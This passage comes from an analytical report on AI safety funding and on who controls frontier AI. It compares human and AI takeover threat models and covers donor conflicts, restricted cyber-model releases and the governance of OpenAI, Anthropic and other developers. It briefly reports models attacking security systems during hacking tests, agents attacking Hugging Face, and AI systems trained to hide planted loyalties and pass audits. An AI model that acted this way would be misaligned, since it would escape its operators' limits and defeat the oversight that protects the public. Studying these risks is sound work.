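The two figures also cover different periods. The $400 million is for one year, while the $4 million is the most that one funder offered for projects lasting up to three years. Spread evenly over three years, the $4 million is $1.3 million a year, or 0.3 per cent of $400 million. But the $400 million includes money for governance, security and training. The whole $4 million round is 2.5 per cent of the $157 million that Coefficient Giving's technical team gave in 2025.

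Leaving out other money for research on who controls AI makes a bigger difference. If a tenth of the $194 million that Coefficient Giving committed outside its technical programme went to such research, that $19 million and the $1.3 million from the Future of Life Institute would together equal 13 per cent of the technical figure. The one-tenth share is invented, but it is consistent with the published totals. Even the two estimates of Coefficient Giving's 2025 total, $351 million and $400 million, differ by about 12 times the $4 million round.

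Grant totals also exaggerate the difference in effort. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for more computing power and for salaries high enough to compete for top talent. A historian of coups needs far less of either. If an alignment researcher costs three times as much to support as a historian, a field with three times the budget employs the same number of people. The headcounts are crude, but they show the imbalance in effort better than the grants do.

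### Where to draw the boundary

The Future of Life Institute and Longview funding rounds were mostly about extreme concentration of power, but many people who study control of AI are concerned with more ordinary abuses. The European AI & Society Fund offered $500,000 in fellowships for research on the market power of large AI companies in its *Call for proposals*. Its *Four programmes to shape AI* sets out a plan to raise at least €10 million to challenge harmful uses of AI under European law and build a political agenda for AI in the public interest, although much of that is campaigning rather than research.

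Humanity AI, an initiative of several large American foundations, is much bigger. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists more than $500 million in new investment over five years, with a focus on democracy, education, culture, work and security. If the foundations divided the money evenly among these five areas, democracy would get about $20 million a year. That might fund both research on who controls AI and other work, such as teaching voters to recognise fake videos.

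Some relevant research, such as Singh's book on coups and Bovens's work on accountability, never mentions AI. The American Political Science Association has more than 10,000 members, many of whom study how rulers gain power, keep it or lose it. Together with constitutional and competition lawyers, these political scientists outnumber the 600 technical safety staff many times over.

| Definition of research on controllers | What it covers | Money found | People found | Compared with technical alignment |
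|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Stopping a small group from using advanced AI to gain lasting, unchecked power | Up to $4 million from the Future of Life Institute, the Longview Philanthropy round, and private grants of unknown size | A few dozen in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours | Far smaller |
| Middle | Anything on who holds power over AI and how others can question or remove them, including company boards, market power and government use | The money above, the $500,000 for fellowships, and unknown parts of general governance grants and Humanity AI | An unknown part of the 500 non-technical staff, plus academics | Probably smaller, by an unknown margin |
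| Wide | The middle definition plus constitutional law, competition policy and the political science of coups and democratic decline | Mostly university salaries, which nobody has added up | Many thousands | Much larger |

The narrow definition strongly supports the claim of neglect, and the wide one refutes it. But a wide count that includes every scholar of constitutions is unfair unless it also includes every software tester on the alignment side. Alignment researchers borrow from software testing, computer security and statistics, which together employ far more people than the 600 in the count.

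Most of the argument depends on the middle definition, because it fits what people usually mean when they ask who controls AI. The evidence for that definition is poor. Governance institutes have grown quickly, but their published totals don't separate staff who study export rules for chips from staff who study the voting shares of AI companies. A funder could easily settle much of this by asking its governance grantees to report how they divide their time.

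Longview Philanthropy asks applicants to focus on AI-enabled concentration of power, not on existing inequalities or technology policy in general. However, it accepts defences that have nothing to do with AI, because many checks on power work against any ruler. A lawyer's proposal to protect government inspectors from dismissal could therefore count as part of the narrow field or as ordinary constitutional law, depending on whether she wrote it for Longview or for a university journal.

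### What the research papers contain

Published papers also indicate how researchers spend their time. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

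They first collected papers whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "language model" or "transformer". A second keyword search, for words such as "safety", "bias" and "oversight", removed roughly half. An OpenAI model then screened the titles and abstracts of the rest and rejected about two-thirds, leaving 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A model sorted each into exactly one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, risks after release, ethics and bias, the safety of AI agents, interpretability, policy and governance, or privacy and security. When institutions wrote a paper together, each got credit in proportion to its number of authors.

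The companies' safety research focused increasingly on alignment and testing, while policy, governance and risks that appear after release stayed low priorities. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. The companies' papers were also far more influential, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each receiving more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

Despite its title, the study can't show how much research there is on who controls AI. Strauss and his co-authors use "AI governance research" to mean technical and applied work on safety and reliability, so most of what they count is alignment or testing in the usual sense. None of their eight categories covers who controls AI. A paper on whether a board can dismiss its chief executive would fall under policy and governance, along with papers on technical standards. A method for finding secret loyalties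 would probably fall under alignment, which includes deception by models, or privacy and security, which includes tampering with training data.

The sampling method would have excluded many relevant papers before the sorting stage. A law review article on OpenAI's ownership might not use any of the technical terms in the first search. The sample also omits Forethought's report on coups, because Forethought is not one of the five companies or six universities. So even if few papers in the sample fall under policy and governance, there could be a large literature elsewhere on who controls AI.

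The study's best evidence is about a related gap, in research on risky uses and effects of AI such as medical advice, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with any of these. They blame commercial incentives, arguing that companies have little reason to publish research that could help someone sue them. They point out that Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, already faces lawsuits alleging that its bots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

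But the figure for universities, which had no such products to protect, was only 6 per cent. If profit explained most of the neglect, the gap would probably be wider. The study's explanation is that companies keep the records of how people use their systems, so academics have little to work with. That may well be true, in which case companies' commercial interests limit academic research as well as their own. But it is hard to distinguish from a simpler explanation, that computer scientists at both companies and universities prefer problems they can study on a benchmark.

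The figures may also be unfair to the companies. Strauss and his co-authors left out system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, which sometimes include tests of persuasion. Safety also made up 16 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'. Besides profit, Strauss and his co-authors name a second cause, the belief that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Researchers who hold that belief would work on alignment first even if it earned their employer nothing.

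### Who pays, and what they own

People who distrust AI companies often suspect that the companies' money steers researchers away from studying corporate power. Some of the largest donors to AI safety have a financial interest in these companies. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also invested in Anthropic that year. More such donors may follow, since Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy.

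The OpenAI Foundation's position is the most awkward, because it controls the appointment of OpenAI's directors and owns part of the company. Its programme on what it calls AI resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people, but not research on who should be able to remove OpenAI's directors. That may be because the programme is new and other problems seemed more urgent. Still, it would be unwise to rely on the foundation to fund research into whether it should keep its powers.

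Donors can influence research without giving orders. A young researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic may avoid a project on limiting the power of Anthropic's executives. Coefficient Giving says it competes for staff with AI companies that could pay some candidates millions of dollars a year, and it hopes more company employees will leave to found safety organisations. Such moves bring useful knowledge into the charities, but they also mean that grantmakers, grantees and company staff are often former or future colleagues, who tend to trust one another's intentions.

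At least part of this suspicion has a good answer. Coefficient Giving began funding work on AI risk in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, so Moskovitz's shares cannot explain why it chose the subject or why it favoured technical research at the start. Shareholders would also lose everything in the kind of disaster MIRI worries about, which gives them an honest reason to fund alignment. And Longview, which directs money from wealthy donors, is asking for research on what AI companies should refuse to sell to governments, a topic that a funder determined to protect the companies would be unlikely to choose.

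Organisations that depend on these donors have investigated AI companies too. Coefficient Giving mentions that Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, helped conduct an independent inquiry into how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face. This counts against the idea that donors forbid criticism. But the inquiry examined what AI systems did and why, so it doesn't show that anyone would pay as readily for a study of whether OpenAI's directors can dismiss its chief executive.

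The evidence therefore fits a mild bias better than deliberate suppression. Donors and companies both gain from alignment research, whereas research on who controls AI might lead to recommendations that some of them lose power. Researchers could test for this bias by comparing the projects chosen by funders with and without shares in AI companies, after adjusting for the applications each received. This would be difficult for outsiders because rejected applications are usually confidential.

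Public funding has a similar problem. Ministers and heads of state are controllers too, and a government institute is badly placed to study how an AI system might help its own prime minister ignore a court. Governments sometimes fund their own critics through universities, audit offices and parliamentary committees, but they usually place some legal limits on ministers' control of the money. A public fund for research on controllers would need that protection from the start, although the Alignment Project can do useful technical work without it.

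Foundations without large AI investments have preferences too. The Omidyar Network, one of the foundations behind Humanity AI, also helped pay for the study in which Strauss and colleagues recommend that companies give outside researchers more access to their data. Its support doesn't make the recommendation wrong, just as Moskovitz's shares don't make alignment research worthless. A researcher who wants to criticise both AI companies and the governments that regulate them would do best with several funders with conflicting interests, so that losing one would not end the work.

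## Whether human or AI takeover is the greater danger, and whether remedies conflict

Whether the small budget for research on who controls AI is a mistake depends partly on how likely human takeover is and how much harm it would do. Davidson and 80,000 Hours both rank AI takeover as the bigger problem overall, but Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leaned towards thinking that human takeover would do more harm if it happened. Forethought published the piece as a rough research note and warned that it had less confidence in the methods and conclusions.

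### Ordinary people and ordinary AI systems

Davidson first compared the typical values of people and AI systems. Evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still learn during their lives that some selfish behaviour pays off. AI developers try to reward only good behaviour, and they can watch a system far more closely than a parent can watch a child, sometimes following its reasoning. He therefore expected future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. The systems of early 2025 already struck him as kind, humble and cooperative.

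Later evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which models were given very hard hacking tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while its successor Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own products with the usual safeguards switched off, and cheating on a task is very different from cruelty. Still, the result for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a model can be pleasant in conversation and yet ignore limits when pursuing a goal.

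Davidson expected developers to run short of internet text and train their systems increasingly on games, programming and research tasks that a computer can score. Such training rewards persistence and efficiency, and a system with only those drives might fill the future with things people don't value. One remedy he suggested was to train an AI programmer in a simulated company, where developers would sometimes judge how it treated its colleagues and customers.

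### What a takeover would reveal

The average person doesn't try to take over the world, so Davidson then compares the people who would seize power with the AI systems that would. AI looks worse at first, because we know roughly what people want and how much they differ, but much less about what future AI systems will want.

As an invented example, suppose we could score how good someone's values are from 0 to 100. People average 50, and nearly all score between 30 and 70. AI systems average 70 but could score anything from 0 to 100. If only those below 40 seize power, nearly all the human usurpers will score between 30 and 40, while the AI usurpers could score as low as 0. AI systems would have better values on average, but the ones that took over would probably have worse values than the people who did.

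Davidson then argues that this picture is misleading, because a system with excellent aims might also seize power to achieve them. Developers try to give AI systems both good values and a willingness to accept correction and respect the law. A takeover would be strong evidence that they had failed to instil that willingness, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to instil good values. He also doubts that AI systems will want anything incomprehensible, because he thinks people and machines learn similar concepts.

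Davidson thinks human takeover could select strongly for bad character. People willing to seize power for themselves are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous, and some want revenge or enjoy cruelty. He considers sadism and revenge less likely in AI. He grants that a usurper might behave better once securely in power, because a ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone. 80,000 Hours makes the same point but adds that spite and fanaticism would remain, and that even a well-meaning ruler would face no consequences for abandoning people whose interests had become inconvenient.

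Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. An AI system able to take over the world would probably be too intelligent to make enormous blunders, such as mishandling a rival's threats. But he admits that a human ruler could avoid the same mistakes by taking AI advice, so the point counts mainly against rulers who wouldn't listen.

### Replies to Davidson

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Davidson asked whether the difficulty of alignment would affect the harm done by an AI takeover or only its probability. Hubinger replied that it would affect both, because the difficulty that made a system seize power would also tend to make its values worse.

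This reply is strong because it applies Davidson's own method. An AI takeover would be evidence that alignment was hard, in which case developers probably failed to instil good values too. Hubinger also expected developers to rely more on rewarding results, which he thought would make alignment much harder than it was with the chatbots Davidson had in mind.

Another commenter pointed out that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended. In one case, a system that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify rulers. The user kave replied that an unintended goal, such as looking for rulers, can still be comprehensible. But that is not enough for Davidson's argument, because he expects AI systems to pursue aims that are broadly good by human standards, and a comprehensible aim may not be.

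The same commenter argued that AI takeover is much more likely to kill everyone, because almost nobody wants humanity to die out, whereas many unintended AI goals would be easier to achieve without people around. Someone else answered that no human has ever held enough power to test this. Past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, and a Hitler who could replace everyone with machines might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity. The first commenter replied that most human desires, even the desire to make everyone cower in fear, involve other people, and that survivors might one day regain their freedom, which extinction would make impossible.

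People who care most about extinction will therefore probably consider AI takeover worse, even if they accept Davidson's account of human motives. Those who care most about deliberately inflicted suffering might disagree. One participant thought extinction could be better than living under a ruler who caused severe suffering.

A smaller objection is that extra alignment research makes a difference only where developers would otherwise have narrowly failed, and a nearly aligned AI system would probably keep some human values. The gain from success would then be smaller than a comparison of average outcomes suggests. The same reasoning applies to research on who controls AI, since someone whom existing checks almost stopped may be less dangerous than the average tyrant.

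One reader followed Davidson's arguments and concluded, with significant uncertainty, that human takeover would be better in expectation than AI takeover. When people can accept most of the same considerations and still reach opposite conclusions, those considerations can't support a precise estimate. Funders would do better to try a wide range of values for the harm of human takeover and see whether their decision changes.

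### Sharing AI and spreading danger

A remedy for human takeover could be a mistake if it made another danger worse. The most obvious way to prevent a small group from monopolising advanced AI is to give more people access to it. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing the best systems widely when this is safe, and building data centres in democracies other than the United States. But wider access also helps people who want to make biological weapons or attack computer networks.

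Some critics expect most remedies for concentrated power to do more harm than good because they would spread technology that nobody can defend against. They also ask why charities should pay for more sharing when companies already publish models for anyone to download and governments spend heavily on bringing AI into commercial use.

This is a good objection to publishing the most dangerous models, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. It is weaker against access through a company's servers, where the company can watch for misuse and close accounts. It doesn't apply to remedies that spread no capability, such as protecting whistleblowers or barring an army from buying robots that obey only the president.

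### Restricted releases in 2026

In 2026 two companies had to decide how widely to share dangerous capabilities. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

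Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It expected similar capabilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations.

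A week later Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards meant to stop users from hacking infrastructure. Anthropic reserved another version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers, and worked with the US government on its release.

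OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra. It first said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra generally but to give its most advanced cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers at first, and then to members of Daybreak Blue. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes Daybreak Blue as a programme for defensive work, alongside a second tier, Daybreak Red, with models trained to find and test ways of breaking into systems. In November the company added a specialised model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents as better at staying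 within the limits that security researchers set.

These restrictions probably made it harder for outsiders to misuse the models. They also let two companies decide who could defend themselves first. A hospital group or small country without access would benefit from the repairs others made to its software, but it had to wait for them. Anthropic suggested that an independent body that brings together companies and public organisations might eventually be better suited to host large security projects like this one.

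OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the decision. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it may profit from deciding who is safe enough to use a model. That doesn't mean the danger is invented. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, which would be a large expense to take on just to exaggerate a risk.

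The period of exclusive access was short, since the public could use a safeguarded model of the same class after about two months. In October 2026, Anthropic also invited qualified security professionals to apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. Even short delays can give a company's insiders and partners a lasting advantage if they are always one model ahead of everyone else.

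OpenAI's statement also has a gap that matters for research on who controls AI. OpenAI plans for two dangers: malicious people using Astra, and Astra acting without authorisation. The statement notes that Astra could act without authorisation inside the company during development, but doesn't mention that malicious insiders could use it then too. A monitoring system might catch an employee who told Astra to attack a competitor, but it would be much less useful against an executive with the authority to switch the monitoring off.

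### One project or several

A similar conflict arises over whether to merge AI projects. A developer without competitors would face less pressure to neglect safety. 80,000 Hours adds that terrorists would find it harder to get dangerous capabilities if only one organisation had them, and that war between great powers would become impossible if one country held all the power. But the struggle to become that country could be very dangerous, because everyone would know that the losers might never recover.

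Davidson accepts that the remedies conflict. He guesses that a single centralised project would make human takeover more likely and AI takeover less likely. People worried about one kind of takeover should therefore be wary of raising the risk of the other, whether by opposing such a project for fear of human takeover or by promoting one for fear of AI takeover.

The merger's effects depend on how many competitors it would remove. If the United States combined its leading companies, the race among them would end, but the race with China would continue, and so would much of the pressure to move quickly. The combined project would also be a powerful target for anyone who wanted to seize control. A project that included every serious competitor would do more for safety, but its leaders would have no outside rival to restrain them.

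### Restraining companies and strengthening officials

80,000 Hours warns that closer government supervision of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

In June 2026 the US government showed how much power it already had. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the Department of Commerce issued an export control directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the order required the company to keep the models from foreign nationals, including those in the United States. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of American organisations, and by 30 June it had lifted the controls.

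Anthropic complied with the order even though it lost all its customers for those two models, which should somewhat reassure anyone who fears that AI companies have escaped the law. But a government could use the same power to reward its friends, by letting loyal companies use the strongest systems while its critics wait for approval. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that this happened in June, but the episode shows why it is important to know who can issue and overturn such orders.

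### Measures that reduce both risks

In reply to a critic, Davidson argued that reducing the risk of human takeover does not usually increase the risk of AI takeover, and he gave three general reasons.

If winning the AI race could make someone a dictator, competitors have much more to gain from winning and much more to lose from losing, so they will take more risks. Ruling this out would give them less reason to do so. Misaligned AI systems might also exploit ambitious people by offering them power in return for influence, much as the Spanish conquistadors exploited local rivalries. That would be harder if institutions already prevented people from gaining power illegitimately. Someone attempting a coup would also probably do what alignment researchers warn against. They might train AI systems to hide their loyalties and pass audits, deploy them in the army without proper safeguards, and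 carry out AI-written plans that no independent person had checked.

He also named particular measures that he expects to reduce both risks. The table sets out how each might work.

| Measure | Against a human plotter | Against a misaligned AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits | May uncover a loyalty that an executive planted | May uncover a goal that nobody intended |
| Protection against tampering with models | Makes it harder for staff to alter a model secretly | Makes it harder for an AI system to pass its own goals on to its successors |
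| Clear rules for AI in government and the army | Leave less room to present an illegal order as a legal one | Leave less room to exploit vague instructions |
| Transparency about capabilities and large uses of computing power | Helps legislators and rivals notice a secret project | Helps outsiders notice dangerous capabilities early |

Davidson is less sure about transparency. Someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might worry that transparency would hinder it. Davidson himself thinks nobody should trust a single company or project that much.

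The list is good evidence that the two aims are not generally opposed, but it also complicates the case for a separate budget. Audits and protection against tampering need technical staff, and people who fear AI takeover already have a reason to fund both. A donor who only wanted more audits could fund alignment researchers. Research on who controls AI adds most where a technical measure depends on an institution, for instance in deciding who appoints the auditors and what happens if they find that the chief executive planted a secret loyalty in the AI.

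### What the next dollar is worth

Side effects can reverse a funding decision, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI takeover has a probability of 10 per cent and would destroy everything of value in the future, which counts as a loss of 1. Human takeover has a probability of 2 per cent and a loss of 0.5. Donors spend $200 million a year on preventing AI takeover and $10 million on preventing human takeover, and each doubling of either budget removes the same proportion of its risk. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to:

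probability × loss ÷ present spending

AI takeover: 10 × 1 ÷ 200 = 0.05

Human takeover: 2 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.10

Without side effects, then, the next dollar does twice as much good if it goes towards preventing human takeover.

Now suppose that work against human takeover has a side effect. For every percentage point of human-takeover risk it removes, it adds *s* points of AI-takeover risk. Removing the first point saves 0.5, while the added risk costs *s*, so the calculation becomes:

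2 × (0.5 − *s*) ÷ 10

If *s* is 0.25, the result is 0.05, and the work has no advantage over alignment. If *s* is more than 0.5, the result is negative and the work does net harm. But if the work reduces both risks, as Davidson expects audits to do, *s* is negative. If *s* is −0.25, the next dollar spent on the work would do three times as much good as a dollar spent on preventing AI takeover.

Preventing a human takeover could have a harmful side effect if, for example, the takeover would have ended the AI race. If ending the race removed all further risk of AI takeover, preventing the human takeover would bring back the usual 10 per cent risk, so *s* would be 0.1. Work against human takeover would still come out ahead, at 0.08. But someone who thinks the chance of AI takeover is 90 per cent would set *s* at 0.9, and would have to conclude that preventing a coup does harm.

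That conclusion is much less convincing once we consider how the coup would happen. Its leader would have to trust AI systems with enormous power while most of the people who might supervise those systems opposed him. Other countries might keep racing. The AI systems might leave him in office only until they no longer needed him. If they did faithfully hand him power, that would suggest alignment had already been going well, so the coup would have prevented less AI-takeover risk than it seemed to. These are all reasons to think *s* is smaller.

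The result also depends heavily on the loss from human takeover, which Davidson and his critics disagree about. The next table varies only that figure.

| Loss from human takeover | Value of the next dollar compared with AI takeover, if there are no side effects | Value of *s* at which the two are equal | Value of *s* above which the work does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 times | −0.15 | 0.1 |
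| 0.5 | 2 times | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 times | 0.75 | 1 |

A donor who agrees with Davidson would use the bottom row, or an even higher loss, and could tolerate fairly large side effects. A donor who thinks extinction is by far the worst part of any takeover might use the top row, and should then prefer work on human takeover only if it also reduces AI-takeover risk by more than 0.15 points for every point of human-takeover risk it removes. Audits for secret loyalties might meet that standard, but a campaign to publish every advanced model very probably wouldn't.

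## Whether those who run AI can be restrained or removed

An audit that uncovers a secret loyalty does little good unless somebody can act on it against the wishes of the person who planted it. In most companies that job falls first to the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, but the company reinstated him five days later.

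### OpenAI's board in November 2023

At the time, a charity controlled OpenAI's business. Investors had no seats on the charity's board, and the directors' duty was to ensure that advanced AI benefited humanity, whether or not anyone made a profit. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. In public they said only that he had not been consistently candid with them. Hardly anyone disputed their power to do this.

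The directors had much less power over what happened next. Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, supplied the computers that ran its models and held rights to use its technology. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman would lead a new research group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The signers included Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. The employees also had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. By Tuesday night the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left.

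Forethought treats people's refusal to cooperate as a check on leaders. At OpenAI, the staff's refusal protected the leader from the board that was supposed to check him. Automation could strengthen or weaken a board's power over an executive. If AI systems did most of the work, a board would have less to fear from a walkout, but an executive who controlled those systems might ignore the board.

It isn't clear that the dismissal deserved to succeed. The board gave employees no examples of what Altman had done, so they had little reason to take its side. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said months later that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. A law firm hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings and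 returned Altman to the board. Whether or not the directors were right about Altman, they had the authority to dismiss him and were overruled by people with no formal say in the decision.

### OpenAI's present structure and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its charity's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states, and after talks with them OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in charge. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) describes months of tense negotiation with California's attorney general and values the charity's stake at $130 billion at the time of the change. The charity, now called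 the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model.

This is one of the clearest cases of public officials restraining a frontier developer, and they did it with ordinary charity law. But the power they preserved for the foundation, to remove the company's directors, may be weaker than it seems. When the new structure took effect in October 2025, almost all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly have had to remove themselves.

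Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who left its board in 2018 and later started the competitor xAI, asked a court to remove Altman, reverse the 2025 restructuring and award $150 billion in damages, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. In May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed these claims. Musk said he would appeal, and SFist reports that a separate question about competition law remained open.

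Because Musk sued too late, the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. It might not have removed them even if he had sued in time. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes the judge as deeply hesitant to undo what the attorneys general had negotiated.

The trial made Altman answer questions in public. Musk's lawyer asked him whether he was honest and questioned him about former colleagues' statements, including Murati's that he told different people opposite things. Altman replied repeatedly that he had not seen their testimony. The trial met two of Bovens's three conditions for accountability, information and debate, but the time limit ruled out the third, consequences. Musk, who brought the case, is one of the world's richest men, and OpenAI's lawyer called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. People with no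 commercial interest in weakening OpenAI would struggle to pay for a similar trial.

### Who holds the votes elsewhere

Anthropic has tried to make some of its directors independent of investors. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They can appoint and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and the company designed that share to grow into a majority. The trust has appointed several directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees also have the same problem as OpenAI's old board. If they forced out a popular chief executive, staff could leave, and the companies that supply Anthropic with money and computing power could side with the executive.

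Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders combined. He owns less than 15 per cent of the shares, but most of his carry ten votes each, which gives him about 60 per cent of the votes. He is also chairman and chief executive. Shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, and most of the votes he doesn't control have gone in favour, but his votes have defeated the proposal each time.

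Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a similar share structure, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, does not control the votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of them, so they could replace the board and have it dismiss him. Pichai is therefore easier to remove than Zuckerberg, although only Page and Brin, acting together, can be sure of doing it.

xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. In filings from before the two companies merged, Musk held almost four-fifths of SpaceX's votes.

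| Developer | Who can remove directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Use of these powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The company's board | The charity's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and took him back within five days |
| Anthropic | The trust, for the seats it fills; shareholders, for the others | The board | The trust has appointed directors, but has announced no removals |
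| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his majority of the votes | The board, whose members he can replace | Never against him |
| Google | Page and Brin together, through Alphabet | Alphabet's board | Page handed over to Pichai in 2019 by agreement |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | SpaceX's board, whose members he can replace | Never against him |

Giving every share one vote would make Zuckerberg and Musk easier to replace, but it would not make them answer to the public. Shareholders usually dismiss an executive for losing money, and they might punish one who delayed a profitable model because it was dangerous. A founder with secure control can delay the model without risking dismissal, but if he refuses to delay it, only a government can overrule him.

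### What the new laws can do

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both mainly target developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

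The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An FTC official confirmed the industry-wide inquiry, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

| Authority | What developers must disclose | Who judges | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
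| California | A safety plan, a report on each new model, serious incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in immediate danger), and summaries of catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models | The attorney general brings a case and a court decides | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | A safety plan, and serious incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers, and the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
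| European Union | Technical documents and a summary of training data; for the most capable models, also risk assessments and serious incidents | The European Commission, subject to the EU's courts | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also order a model off the market |
| Federal Trade Commission | Whatever the commission demands in its investigation | The commissioners, and then the courts | Orders to change conduct, with fines mostly for breaking an order |

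Penalties are much larger in the European Union than in California. California can fine a company at most $1 million for one violation, while investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in the spring of 2026. A company with €30 billion in annual revenue could owe the European Union €900 million, which is large enough to concern its board. The Commission can also take a model off the market, which could cost a company even more.

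California requires one disclosure directly relevant to those who control AI, a summary of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. The summary gives state officials some idea of what the company's leaders have at their disposal before a model's release. But the company writes the summary itself, and an executive planning to misuse a model is unlikely to disclose that plan. The same law does protect some employees who report a serious danger.

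None of these laws addresses whose orders a model puts first or who could overrule the chief executive, and none lets a regulator remove a chief executive. American banking regulators have had the power for decades to remove a bank's officers for serious misconduct and ban them from the industry. A legislature that wanted to give regulators the same power over AI executives could start by copying the banking statute.

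Developers can also fight disclosure in court. xAI is trying to block a separate California law that makes AI companies publish information about their training data. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed unconvinced by xAI's challenge at a hearing in November 2026. The judges cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. If they rule against xAI, states will have a stronger legal basis for requiring companies to publish information.

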